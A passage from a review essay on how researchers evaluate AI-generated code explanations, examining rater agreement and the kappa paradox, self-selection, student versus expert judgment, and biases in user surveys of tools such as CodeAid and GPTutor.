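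The answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) still cites the result as a finding about ChatGPT, without naming the model. Newer models explain code far better. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 described C and C++ functions from seven angles, such as memory access and control flow. Two reviewers checked 210 of these explanations, covering 30 functions. One rated 205 fully correct and the other 209, and they rated the rest partially correct.

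The reviewers were willing to mark explanations down. They rated only 122 and 138 of 210 explanations by a much smaller DeepSeek model fully correct. However, the task made errors less likely, because the models were instructed to record missing information instead of guessing and not to judge whether the function was safe. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), raters gave the lowest correctness score to 6–7% of the explanations by the GPT models tested, and to at most just over 1% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All the models were weaker on completeness.

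Scores are lower on harder material. Zhang and colleagues asked nine models conceptual questions from a second-year course in OCaml, a less widely used programming language. GPT-4o reached the top level in 58.4% of its answers and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 16.8%. The top level required a clear strategy and concise text as well as correctness, so the remaining answers were not all incorrect. Both models are now old.

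### Calculating kappa

For two raters, Cohen's kappa makes its correction for chance as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave their usual number of "correct" and "flawed" verdicts at random. In a made-up example, raters A and B judge two batches of 100 explanations. About half the explanations in one batch are flawed, and nearly all in the other are correct.

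| | Half flawed | Few flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 88 |
| Only A says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "flawed" | 45 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the second batch, each rater calls 93 explanations correct and 7 flawed. By chance, both would say "correct" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of cases and "flawed" in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, a total of 87%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. The raters agree just as often as in the first batch, but kappa is far lower, as it was for Chen and colleagues' ratings of conversational tone.

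*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

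Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the second batch, each rater flagged seven explanations, but only two were flagged by both. That is poor agreement if the study is meant to find flawed explanations, so the low kappa is more than a side effect of the explanations being good. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each verdict, which here gives 95% for "correct" and 29% for "flawed". They also describe an adjusted kappa that does not account for how common each verdict is, but it would be 0.80 for both batches and so would hide the problem. The four counts in the table take up little space and let readers calculate any of these figures.

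The GPT-5.4 explanations are an extreme case. One reviewer found five of the 210 less than fully correct and the other found one. Kappa depends on whether that one was among the five. If it was, the reviewers agreed on 98% of the explanations and kappa was 0.33, which is modest agreement. If it wasn't, they agreed on 97% and kappa was slightly below zero, which is no better than chance.

Trad and colleagues report 83.1% agreement for both models together, with a kappa of 0.50, which they link to the large share of correct explanations. The reviewers disagreed on 71 of 420 explanations. If these are the same labels as in the totals above, at most six of the disagreements concerned GPT-5.4. The reviewers would then have agreed almost perfectly on GPT-5.4's explanations, which had few errors, but only 68% or 69% of the time on the DeepSeek model's, which had many.

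A very high kappa also deserves scrutiny. Oli and colleagues' two graduate students, working independently, reached a kappa of 0.957 for correctness. With 93% of the explanations correct, this means they disagreed on only about one in 200, perhaps partly because some of the errors were obvious. The sample included explanations generated at a temperature of 1.5, only 71% of which were correct, and the researchers had already noticed that high temperatures produce nonsense.

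### Authors with a stake in the result

Researchers who rate explanations usually have some interest in the outcome. Sarsa and colleagues wanted to show what Codex could offer teachers, and Trad and colleagues built a system that relies on the explanations they evaluated. Researchers can also have an interest in finding errors, since a high error rate makes a paper about ChatGPT's answers more striking. These interests can affect ratings without any dishonesty. If one line in ten is borderline, a generous rater and a severe one can differ by ten percentage points while both follow the rules.

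Setting strict rules beforehand helps guard against bias, especially when the rules make the result the authors hope for less likely, as they did for Sarsa and colleagues. Informal impressions lack this safeguard. Oli and colleagues quote an early report by MacNeil and colleagues, who had noticed no significant mistakes "at a cursory glance", a claim that readers can't check.

Outside raters are a further safeguard. For *WatChat* (2024), a study of explanations of puzzling programs, one author and one person unconnected to the research each read all the explanations and separately drafted a list of statements the explanations might contain. The two lists differed very little. Outsiders can also test the codebook. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with answers to scholarly questions, the research team drew up seven categories of error and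 then asked ten outside experts to assess answers without seeing the list. All seven categories came up in the experts' comments, so they reflected more than the team's preoccupations.

If outsiders only rate the explanations, the authors still choose the code and the prompts. Sarsa and colleagues used well-known exercises from their own teaching. Oli and colleagues point out that such exercises, and explanations of them, may be in a model's training data.

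### What experts no longer find difficult

Outside experts are no better placed than a study's authors to judge what beginners find easy. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers assessed a language model's feedback to programming students. They rated 55 of 60 responses correct and the other five partially correct, but individual teachers' average ratings for teaching quality ranged from 3.20 to 4.61. One reason was that, without asking the students, the teachers could only guess whether terms such as "Stack Overflow" were too advanced for them, and they disagreed.

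Such guesses also get into codebooks. Kabir and colleagues classed 77% of ChatGPT's answers as not concise, and a third of those contained "excess" information, which the codebook defines as information that readers don't need to understand the answer. One example was long definitions, which an experienced programmer can do without but a student who has never met the term may need to follow the answer. Sarsa and colleagues' one lenient rule may also come from overlooking what beginners need. Programmers hardly notice a line that sets a total to 0 before a loop, but a beginner may well wonder what it's for.

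Experts can avoid some guesswork by checking an explanation against the course material, for instance by marking every term the students haven't yet encountered.

### Separate verdicts before discussion

Raters can record their verdicts separately and calculate their agreement before they discuss the cases where they differ. *WatChat* followed this order for its list of statements. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misinformation, one author and two graduate students graded replies without seeing each other's grades and gave a written reason for each one. Two of them graded the same 60 replies and disagreed on 18, but only two of those disagreements crossed the threshold that the study used for its results. Readers can see from these figures that the grading was difficult but that the difficulty hardly affected the main finding.

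Trad and colleagues' reviewers also worked separately at first, but the published agreement was measured after they had reconsidered their differences using the codebook, so it doesn't show how much they initially disagreed.

In *Explaining Explanation* (2023), five experienced programmers judged explanations in code reviews, and an explanation counted as correct if at least four of them said it was. This rule prevents one careless rater from overturning a correct explanation but, like taking the median, it also discards an error that only one rater noticed. A discussion after the vote would take longer, but it would give that rater a chance to show the others the line with the error.

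Publishing the individual labels lets readers settle some of these questions. Kabir and colleagues released their codebook and data, so anyone who considers a wrong heading trivial can remove the terminology errors and recalculate the 52% figure. With similar data for the 174 Codex lines, a teacher could accept "if" for `elif` in the speeding program, reject it in FizzBuzz, and calculate a separate score for each program.

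## Students as raters

Students are the intended readers of most of these explanations, so they seem the natural people to ask. Two early studies collected student ratings of explanations written by the same version of GPT-3. In one, students in an online course could choose whether to open an explanation and whether to rate it. In the other, almost everyone in a large course rated explanations during a lab session.

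### Explanations at the press of a button

For *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), MacNeil, Kim and colleagues added explanations to the e-book of a web development course at Aalto University in Finland. For each of 13 pieces of JavaScript code, GPT-3 wrote five line-by-line explanations, five summaries and five concept lists, 195 texts in all. Three buttons under each piece of code opened one explanation of each type. Students saw a note saying that an AI had generated the text, and they could rate it in a short form.

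The trial ran for three weeks in the summer of 2022. Of the 116 students who opened the e-book, 58 opened at least one explanation. They looked at three on average, for about 50 seconds each.

MacNeil and colleagues had students rate code explanations on a form with two sliders from 1 to 5, both preset to 3. Each slider came with one of two statements, so no student rated all four. If a student closed the form without touching it, the system recorded two 3s. The researchers therefore dropped the 61 forms with a 3 on both sliders, along with two from students who had closed the explanation too soon to have read it, and kept the remaining 45.

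| Slider | Statement | Mean | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The explanation matched the code | 4.5 | 29 |
| One | I knew what the code did before viewing the explanation | 4.6 | 16 |
| Two | The explanation was useful for my learning | 3.8 | 18 |
| Two | The explanation was useful for me | 3.9 | 28 |

Some of the dropped 3s may have been sincere. If k of them were real ratings of usefulness for learning, the mean for that statement would be

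(18 × 3.8 + k × 3) / (18 + k)

If all 61 dropped forms were real neutral ratings of the statement about learning, its mean would fall from 3.8 to 3.2. That is the lowest it could be, but it is unrealistic because many of the dropped forms must have carried the other usefulness statement. The statement about learning received about two fifths of the usefulness ratings that MacNeil and colleagues kept. If it had the same share of the dropped forms, 24 of them would count and the mean would be 3.3. Most of the 61 forms probably came from students who just closed the window, so the true mean is likely nearer 3.8. Still, the data are compatible with both "somewhat useful" and "barely better than neutral", and a slider without a starting position would have shown which was right.

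### Who bothers to rate

The calculation covers students who opened an explanation without filling in the form, but it can't cover the 58 who never opened one. The raters chose whether to take part, which researchers call self-selection, and their reasons may be related to the ratings they gave.

Students using the e-book also chose which explanations to open, and this determined which ones received ratings. They made 176 views, so at least 19 of the 195 explanations were never opened. At least 150 had no rating that counted. In one chapter, 42% of readers opened an explanation of the first piece of code, but only about 10% did so on later pages. The figure rose to about a third in a later chapter with harder code. MacNeil and colleagues attributed the early peak to curiosity about the new buttons.

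They also point out that self-selection could work in either direction, since keen students may explore more and struggling students may need more help. The 4.6 rating for already knowing the code suggests that most raters were not struggling, but students gave that rating after opening the explanation, and a clear explanation can make readers feel they already knew the code. A short question beforehand, such as what the code prints for a given input, would have been a more reliable measure.

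Students who already understand the code can judge well whether an explanation matches it, so the 4.5 is more credible than it would be from beginners who didn't. For the same reason, the usefulness scores are a poor measure of how much the explanations would help someone who needs them. The e-book also already contained the teacher's explanations. Students who said they had known the code gave lower usefulness scores, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.44. However, only 16 of the forms asked about prior knowledge, which is too few to distinguish correlations of this size from chance. That would take more than 20 pairs of ratings.

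Students opened line-by-line explanations most often (103 of 176 views), possibly because the button for them was on the far left. They rated these explanations lowest for learning, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. MacNeil and colleagues read the explanations rated 1 or 2 and found that nearly all were correct. Their faults were excessive detail about trivial parts of the code, the wrong type of content for the button, and code mixed into the text.

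### A whole course as raters

Self-selection hardly affects the study by Leinonen and colleagues, because 954 of the roughly 1,000 students in the course took part. In a first lab session, students at the University of Auckland explained three short C functions: `LargestValue`, one that counted the zeros in an array, and one that averaged its negative numbers. Two weeks later, each student rated four explanations drawn at random from a pool of 54, half written by students and half by GPT-3. The raters had therefore already worked through the functions themselves and, like the raters in Finland, were not reading the explanations out of need.

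| | Students' explanations | GPT-3's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 4.12 |
| Accurate summary (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Length (3 is ideal, lower is too short) | 2.75 | 2.66 |
| Average number of characters | 811 | 760 |

The differences in ease and accuracy are statistically significant, and the p-value for ease has 30 zeros after the decimal point, mostly because each source received roughly 1,900 ratings. With that many ratings, even a difference of a tenth of a step would probably have been significant.

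### The common-language effect size

Leinonen and colleagues measured the size of the differences with the common-language effect size. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of a GPT-3 explanation is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a student's explanation, with a tie counting as half. It was about 60% for ease and 56% for accuracy, where 50% would mean no difference.

Leinonen and colleagues describe these figures as the share of pairs in which GPT-3's explanation was easier or more accurate. This overlooks ties, which can matter a great deal on a five-step scale. Suppose GPT-3's explanations were rated 5, 4 and 4, and the students' 4, 4 and 3. Of the nine possible pairs, GPT-3's explanation is rated higher in five and tied in four. The effect size counts each tie as half a win, so it is (5 + 2) / 9, or 78%. This seems to imply that the students won the other 22% of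 pairs, but they won none. In the study, the median was 4 for both sources on both questions, so ties must have been common. If 30% of the pairs were tied, "60 to 40" would mean that GPT-3 had the higher rating in 45% of pairs and the student in 25%.

The gap between the two shares is about 20 percentage points for ease and 12 for accuracy, however the ties are split. This gap, expressed as a number between −1 and 1, is the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0.21 for ease and 0.12 for accuracy. Leinonen and colleagues call the effects weak because both values are below 0.3.

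Pooling all the ratings could favour GPT-3 if lenient raters happened to see more of its explanations, since some students saw explanations from only one source. If explanations were drawn at random, about 11% of students would see four from the same source, and about 39%, some 370 people, would see two from each. Leinonen and colleagues briefly analysed the students who saw two from each and report similar effects, though without figures. This makes such a bias unlikely. These students rated texts from the same pool, so the analysis can't show whether the 54 explanations were a fair selection.

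### Were the 54 explanations a fair selection?

The students had written 963 explanations of each function. Leinonen and colleagues sorted them by length and drew three at random from the shortest tenth, three from the longest tenth and three from the 80% in between. Very short and very long texts therefore made up two thirds of the student explanations in the pool but only a fifth of what students wrote. The researchers describe generating nine GPT-3 explanations per function, with no selection by length. The raters thus compared GPT-3's ordinary output with an unrepresentative sample of student explanations.

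The effect of this on the averages depends on how students rated the extremes, and the published results are not broken down by length. It is possible, though, to work out what would have to be true for GPT-3's advantage to disappear. Let M be the mean rating of the middle group and E the mean of the two extreme groups together. In the pool, M counts for one third and E for two thirds. In the course as a whole, M would count for 80% and E for 20%. For accuracy, the conditions are

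(M + 2E) / 3 = 3.78 and 0.8M + 0.2E = 4.00

which gives M = 4.1 and E = 3.6. That is quite plausible. Among the students' explanations of `LargestValue`, accuracy scores of 3.3 and 4.5 both occurred, so a gap of half a step between the groups would be unremarkable. A representative sample of student texts might have matched GPT-3 for accuracy.

For ease, the same calculation gives M = 4.3 and E = 3.5. This is much less plausible, because the middle group's average would have to be higher than the 4.2 that the best-rated student explanation of `LargestValue` scored for ease. GPT-3's advantage in ease is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than 0.37. If students liked the longest texts as much as they disliked the shortest, the selection would have changed the ratings little on either question.

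Leinonen and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the ratings, since the average length was about the same for both sources. But a mix of very short and very long texts can have the same average length as a set of medium ones. Drawing the student texts at random from all 963 would have been fairest, though weighting the three groups by their real share would also have worked.

The two sources also had different instructions. The students had to write "a short description of what you believe is the intended purpose" of each function, so those who wrote one brief sentence followed the instructions.

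### The same sentence, rated twice

The lowest-rated student explanation of `LargestValue` was "to find the largest value within the array". The lowest-rated GPT-3 explanation was the true summary mentioned earlier, that the code "returns the largest value in an array of integers". These two explanations received different ratings even though their content is nearly identical.

| | Ease | Accuracy | Length |
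|---|---|---|---|
| Student's phrase | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3's sentence | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Best-rated student explanation | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Best-rated GPT-3 explanation | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Both short texts are true, but the raters seem to have given higher ratings to more detailed explanations even when asked about accuracy. Leinonen and colleagues suggest that short explanations added little to what students could already learn from the function's name. The average length rating for both sources was on the "too short" side, which is consistent with this.

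GPT-3's sentence most likely did better than the student's phrase because it was more fluent. GPT-3 wrote a complete sentence with a capital letter and a full stop, while the student wrote a fragment. Detail doesn't explain the difference. The fragment is almost as easy to understand, yet it scored 0.8 lower for ease. It also scored 0.4 lower for accuracy, which is more than the average difference between GPT-3 and the students. Each text was the lowest rated of nine from its source, so chance probably exaggerates their low scores. Even so, better style alone could produce an accuracy gap as large as the one the study found.

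In the table, the best student explanation has the same rating as GPT-3's best, so for this function GPT-3's advantage was mainly that its weaker explanations were less bad than the students' weaker ones.

Students favoured detail less clearly in their comments than in their ratings. Leinonen and colleagues analysed 100 answers to the question of what makes a code explanation useful. In 36 of them, students mentioned details such as variable names, inputs and outputs, and in 21 they asked for a line-by-line account. In 40 they commented on length, but they disagreed about how long an explanation should be. Many wanted as much information as possible in as few words as possible.

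Leinonen and colleagues list several other limits. The raters were beginners, and more advanced students may prefer shorter, more abstract explanations. Teachers or experienced students could probably write better explanations than those in the pool. The functions were simple and free of bugs. Above all, the study measured students' perceptions, not whether they learned anything.

### How the finding changed in citation

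Leinonen and colleagues report in their abstract that students rated GPT-3's explanations as easier to understand and more accurate. Later in the paper, they introduce their examples by writing that the explanations "were more accurate and easier to understand". The second wording leaves out the students, so it presents perceived accuracy as actual accuracy.

Later accounts repeated the shorter version of the finding. *CodeAid* (2024), about a programming assistant for a university course, credits the study with showing that language models can generate explanations that are more accurate and easier to understand than students' own. Never Work in Theory's blog post *Comparing Student and LLM Code Explanations* (2023) goes further. It presents the study as apparent evidence that such explanations "will help novice programmers understand code", but the Auckland study did not test understanding.

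The Auckland questionnaire had students rate explanations for ease, accuracy and length. The word "useful" appeared only in its open question about explanations in general, but other papers report that students rated usefulness too. Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues write that students rated the models' explanations as "useful, easier, and more accurate" than students' explanations, and they attribute the finding partly to Sarsa and colleagues, whose raters were the researchers themselves. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* reports the result as usefulness alone, although it shares four authors with the original paper.

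Neither study found that students considered GPT-3's explanations more useful than their classmates'. The e-book study contained no explanations by students, so it can't support the comparison. The mistake is understandable, because that study did ask about usefulness, came out in the same year as the other and had many of the same authors.

### Whether beginners can judge correctness

Leinonen and colleagues did not have experts mark the 54 explanations for correctness, so it is impossible to tell whether students rated the correct ones as more accurate. Two teachers could probably have done this in an afternoon. Later studies tested more directly how well beginners distinguish right from wrong, and the results are discouraging.

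Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, gave 11 first-year computer science students in Barcelona four programs, each with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo on what was wrong with it. The programs were attempts at two exercises: checking whether any rotation of a word is a palindrome, and compressing text such as AAABB to A3B2. The students knew that a program might contain no errors. They worked at home without a time limit and could run the code. For each program, they decided whether the feedback identified real errors and, if they thought it did, rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

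| Feedback | Students who accepted it | Usefulness, if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Palindromes: identified the real error | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| Palindromes: missed the real errors | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Compression: identified some of the real errors | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Compression: invented errors in a working program | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

The students were right in 26 of 40 cases. Eleven of the 40 cases involved a very simple program with a single error, and the students were right in all 11. In the other 29, they were right 15 times, about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

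The usefulness scores are just as worrying, because they don't show that some of the feedback was entirely wrong. Students who believed the invented errors rated that feedback 3.7 on average, while those who accepted the genuine but incomplete feedback on the other compression program rated it 3.0. These averages come from six and five students, respectively, so the order could easily be due to chance.

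When asked for their reasons, many students who had judged the feedback correctly said they had run the code. Some who believed incorrect feedback called it "perfect". Others distrusted feedback because it was confusing or contained no code. These reactions are to the presentation and can lead a student to reject a correct explanation as easily as an incorrect one.

One cause of the difficulty is that beginners often can't read the code well enough to check anything against it. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student read a description of what a function should do and predicted the correct outputs for three inputs, then read a model's code for the task and predicted what that code would actually return. Half of the functions were faulty, and students were told that the outputs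 might differ from the expected ones.

The students predicted all three outputs correctly from the description in 59% of 160 attempts, but from the code in only 32.5%. They did significantly worse when the code was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the function's intended output instead of its actual output at least once. Zi and colleagues see this as a sign that students assumed the code was correct. Some may also have repeated their earlier answer because they couldn't work out a new one, since 18 of them mentioned Python features they didn't know.

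An explanation can influence readers in the same way as the description in this experiment. A student who has just read that a function finds the largest value expects the code to do so, and may misread it as doing so even if it doesn't. The Auckland functions were easier, with familiar loops and helpful names, so students there were probably better able to check the explanations against the code. Researchers who use harder code can't assume that students will be able to do this.

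Extra resources don't necessarily help students detect errors. In *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots?* (2025), which concerns science and technology subjects in general, most learners struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors even with reading materials and internet access. According to Stevens News, which reported on the experiment for the university where it took place, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they were paid a small amount for reports. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the detection rate could be higher, but the payment makes it unlikely that this explains most of the unreported 85%.

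### Students' ratings and teachers' ratings

If beginners overlook errors, they should give higher ratings than people who know more. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, who had programmers rate fault explanations and found that the less experienced group gave higher scores on every question. That group also hardly distinguished between commercial and open-source models, whereas the more experienced group did, especially on whether an explanation was concise and whether it addressed the fault. The groups were small, but a rater who gives everything a high mark is little help in choosing between models. Xu and colleagues nevertheless take the beginners' high scores for usefulness as proof of "substantial educational value".

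Students do not always rate more generously than experts. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) summarises research on feedback in several subjects. In some of the studies, students complained that models' feedback lacked depth, and in one they preferred feedback from people. Some experts rated models' feedback above human feedback, while those in another study found that a third of it needed major revision or a complete rewrite. Most of these studies used different texts and questions, so their results don't show how far students and experts would disagree about the same explanation.

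To find out whether students and teachers rate explanations differently, researchers need to give both groups the same texts. Leinonen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with programming exercises written by students and found that the two groups' ratings differed. They suspect a similar difference for explanations.

Even then, several teachers are better than one. In *Partnering with AI*, one teacher thought it helpful for feedback to reveal a missing calculation, and another did not. A study that compared a student's rating with only one of these teachers' views could have counted the student as a good judge or a poor one, depending on which teacher it had recruited.

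## Tool users as raters

People who open an explanation while working on their own code can say whether it helped, unlike the students in Auckland, who had no use for the explanations they rated. But tool users are also judging a product, often at the request of its makers.

### One example and some interviews

GPTutor is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer selects a function call, the extension looks up the function's source code, which may be in another file, and adds it to its request to GPT-3.5. Its developers, Chen, Huang and colleagues, write in *GPTutor* (2023) that it gives the "most concise and accurate explanations" compared with ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

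GPTutor's developers published a comparison of only one example, which they chose themselves. A short program registers John Doe for a conference by calling `add_attendee`, a function defined in a second file. ChatGPT received only the first file, and its explanation was that the call adds someone to a list of attendees. Copilot's explanation mentioned an API key and an API secret, neither of which is in the program. Only GPTutor's explanation mentioned the database that the second file writes to. The example shows the value of reading the second file, but anyone could have pasted both files into ChatGPT.

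GPTutor's explanation would also lose marks under the strict rules that Sarsa and colleagues applied to Codex. It describes the function as generating a unique ID "and an optional voucher code". In fact, the function only stores whatever voucher code the caller supplies, and it generates an ID only if the caller hasn't supplied one.

The other evidence comes from preliminary interviews with students, programming teachers and boot camp tutors, who found GPTutor user-friendly and its explanations satisfactory. The paper doesn't give the number of interviewees, a rating scale or any scores. Its acknowledgements thank KryptoCamp, an organisation that one of the authors belonged to, for the preliminary evaluation. Interviews like these can show that people managed to use the extension and liked it, but not that its explanations are accurate, unless the interviewees checked them against the code.

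Chen, Huang and colleagues planned a controlled evaluation with different groups of students, and an analysis of how grades relate to use of the tool. A second *GPTutor* paper, from later in 2023, reports over a thousand downloads but no such evaluation. It cites the first paper to support the claim that GPTutor can give more precise output than ChatGPT and Copilot.

### Twelve weeks of CodeAid

*CodeAid* collected far more evidence. It offered its assistant to about 700 students in a second-year C course for a 12-week semester, and 372 of them sent 8,132 queries. Students had to rate each answer's usefulness from one to five stars before they could ask anything else.

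Two researchers also judged 1,749 of the answers for correctness, and counted answers with even minor inaccuracies as incorrect. In a test on 200 answers, they agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. They found 79% of the answers correct.

| Feature | Share of use | Correct, according to the researchers | Students' average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Question | 38% | 91% | 4.04 |
| Question from Code | 28% | 66% | 3.28 |
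| Help Fix Code | 23% | 63% | 2.67 |
| Explain Code | 5.5% | 95% | 4.17 |
| Help Write Code | 4% | 92% | 3.29 |

Students mostly gave more stars to the CodeAid features that the researchers found more accurate. The exception is Help Write Code, which was rated about the same as Question from Code despite having far fewer errors. CodeAid was designed to give a pseudo-code outline instead of finished code, so a correct answer could still disappoint a student who wanted code to paste in.

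These averages don't show whether students could tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. A student who asks for help with a bug can try the suggested fix and see whether the program still crashes, which probably explains some of the low ratings for Help Fix Code, but students can't test an explanation that way. The researchers found only five errors among the 95 code explanations they checked, too few to show much about whether students notice them.

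Halfway through the semester, the team switched to a newer model and redesigned several features. The share of correct answers rose from 74% to 87%, but the ratings of four of the five features fell. Most of the drops were tiny, though the rating for Help Fix Code fell from 2.88 to 2.38, possibly because the later assignments involved longer programs.

The average rating, weighted by use, nevertheless rose from 3.47 to 3.62. Students asked general questions more often, which they had always rated highly, and asked about bugs less often. If the mix of features had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 3.36. The change in the mix may also account for about half of the rise in correctness. A single score for a whole tool can therefore improve while users become less satisfied with most of its parts.

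### Opinions compared with performance

Controlled studies can test whether users do better with the tool they prefer. In *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (2023), Nam, Macvean and colleagues asked 32 people to modify two unfamiliar Python programs, one that drew charts and one that displayed 3D objects. Each participant used an explainer built into the editor for one program and a web search engine for the other. They had 20 minutes per program to make four small changes, such as making a rabbit sit upright on a chair. They then took a short quiz on their understanding of the library functions in the code.

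Participants rated the explainer higher for usefulness and ease of use, and they felt less rushed and more successful with it. They also completed significantly more changes, but time per change and quiz scores did not differ significantly.

Nam and colleagues describe the gain as 0.47 more changes per person, and Qiao and colleagues repeat that figure in their review. The gain is probably larger, because the 0.47 comes from a quasi-Poisson regression, a model for counts that normally gives its results on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 0.47 means that participants completed about 1.6 times as many changes (e^0.47).

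The quiz result is 0.29 with a standard error of 0.28. Read the same way, this means scores were about a third higher with the explainer, but the 95% range runs from 23% lower to more than twice as high. The result is therefore consistent with the explainer considerably improving understanding or doing some harm. One participant remarked that they needed surprisingly little reading or understanding of the original program to start changing it, which suggests how people could finish more changes without understanding the program better.

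Nam and colleagues also found a significant gain for professionals but not for students. The two estimates, 0.57 and 0.29, are too close, given their margins of error, to show whether professionals benefit more. Of the 16 "professionals", 13 were researchers and one was a software engineer.

Ratings and performance diverged more clearly in a study of security warnings. Automatic checkers raise these warnings when code looks vulnerable, and developers must decide which are real. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) first showed 20 students and professionals screenshots of warnings, either with explanations by GPT-4 or as they appear in Qodana, an existing checker. On a six-point scale, participants rated GPT-4's explanations 4.24 and Qodana's 3.45. But they judged only 41% of the warnings correctly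 with GPT-4's explanations and 40% with Qodana's.

Johnson and colleagues then built a version that searches the project's code before it explains a warning, and 24 people compared it with its predecessor. The usability score rose from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, and the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. If half the fixes had been correct before, that would raise the share to 72%. Participants were not measurably better at recognising real vulnerabilities, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the two versions are equal. Trust ratings didn't rise either. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the explanations for leading them to the right place quickly.

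People may like a tool because it saves them effort, even if it makes little difference to their results. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025) suggests this explanation and cites an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which most participants preferred to work with Copilot. According to Nam and colleagues, participants in that experiment more often failed to complete their tasks with Copilot than without it.

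### The people who gave up

A survey of current users leaves out everyone who tried the tool, found it useless and stopped. CodeAid required students to give each answer a star rating, but only before asking the next question, so anyone who quit after a bad answer never had to rate it. Several students named the compulsory rating as a reason for not using CodeAid.

The remaining ratings came disproportionately from enthusiasts. Of the roughly 300 students who shared their data, the 159 who asked fewer than ten questions each account for at most 20% of the queries, while the 34 heaviest users account for at least 27%. Researchers can correct this imbalance by averaging each student's ratings before averaging across students, but the answers that nobody rated will still be missing.

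CodeAid's weekly surveys were more helpful because students who didn't use the tool also answered them, for a small amount of course credit. Most of these students felt they didn't need it, while others mentioned bad experiences or distrust of AI. Not needing the tool isn't evidence about the quality of its answers, but the other reasons suggest that the star ratings were too favourable.

Laboratory studies lose fewer participants than studies of tools in everyday use. Participants in the study by Nam and colleagues received a $25 gift card for a session of about 90 minutes. One who got "very annoyed" with the explainer still answered the questionnaire, but might have closed the tool after five minutes in everyday work.

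### Politeness and novelty

People tend to rate a product kindly when its maker is present or will read their answers, and they may be especially careful if the maker also teaches the course. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a Python tutor that 39 business students in Linz used for four weeks. The students learned about it from a video and from their instructor, who presented it in class. They rated their trust in its answers at 4.03 out of 5, but the researchers didn't report checking whether the answers were correct, and they left measuring learning to future work.

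The instructor's support may have raised that score. One CodeAid user trusted the assistant more than Google because it was part of the course. Students in Linz rated their overall experience at 3.90, but when asked to compare the tutor with ChatGPT, they rated its advantage for learning at only 3.38, not far above neutral.

The wording of a questionnaire can encourage favourable answers too. *ClassAid* (2026), a study of an AI system for programming classes, asked users whether they agreed that "The feedback from ClassAid is accurate" and that it "is intelligent". These statements name the product and praise it, so disagreeing means criticising it. A more neutral request would be "Describe any mistake you found in the last explanation". It also helps if someone outside the project runs the sessions and the participants don't know which version is new.

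Novelty can also raise scores, because people enjoy exploring a new tool and may forgive its faults for a while. Nam and colleagues note this possible problem in their study, where participants compared a new explainer with a familiar search engine. Participants also received a tutorial for the explainer but not for the search engine.

A longer study gives the novelty of a tool time to wear off. CodeAid's Explain Code feature scored 4.19 before the midterm update and 4.16 after it, so novelty was probably not the main reason for its high rating. But if the students who lost interest had stopped using it by then, the later score would be too high because it left them out.

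### Explanation, interface and speed

A rating of "the tool" covers more than its explanations. The Linz survey's overall average of 3.84 included an item on whether the tutor treated students respectfully, which got the highest score, 4.62. It also included a group of items about ChatGPT, such as whether students had used it before. When Groher and colleagues sorted 304 of the students' questions to the tutor, only 13 were requests to explain code, although they counted only questions sent without the task or the student's code attached. The 3.84 therefore isn't a rating of code explanations.

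Several students in Linz complained that slow answers interrupted their work. CodeAid's users had the same complaint, so its developers displayed each answer while the model was still writing it. This could improve ratings without changing the explanations. Nam and colleagues had intended to use GPT-4 but found it too slow in trials, so their participants rated the explanations of a weaker, faster model.

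They also acknowledge that having help inside the editor may have been an advantage regardless of the quality of the explanations. To separate these effects, researchers could place a language model and a search engine in the same editor panel, or show identical explanations in two different interfaces. Screenshots, which Johnson and colleagues used in their first study, remove differences in speed, but also remove most of what people do with a tool, such as following a link from the explanation to the code.

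### Usage logs and feedback buttons

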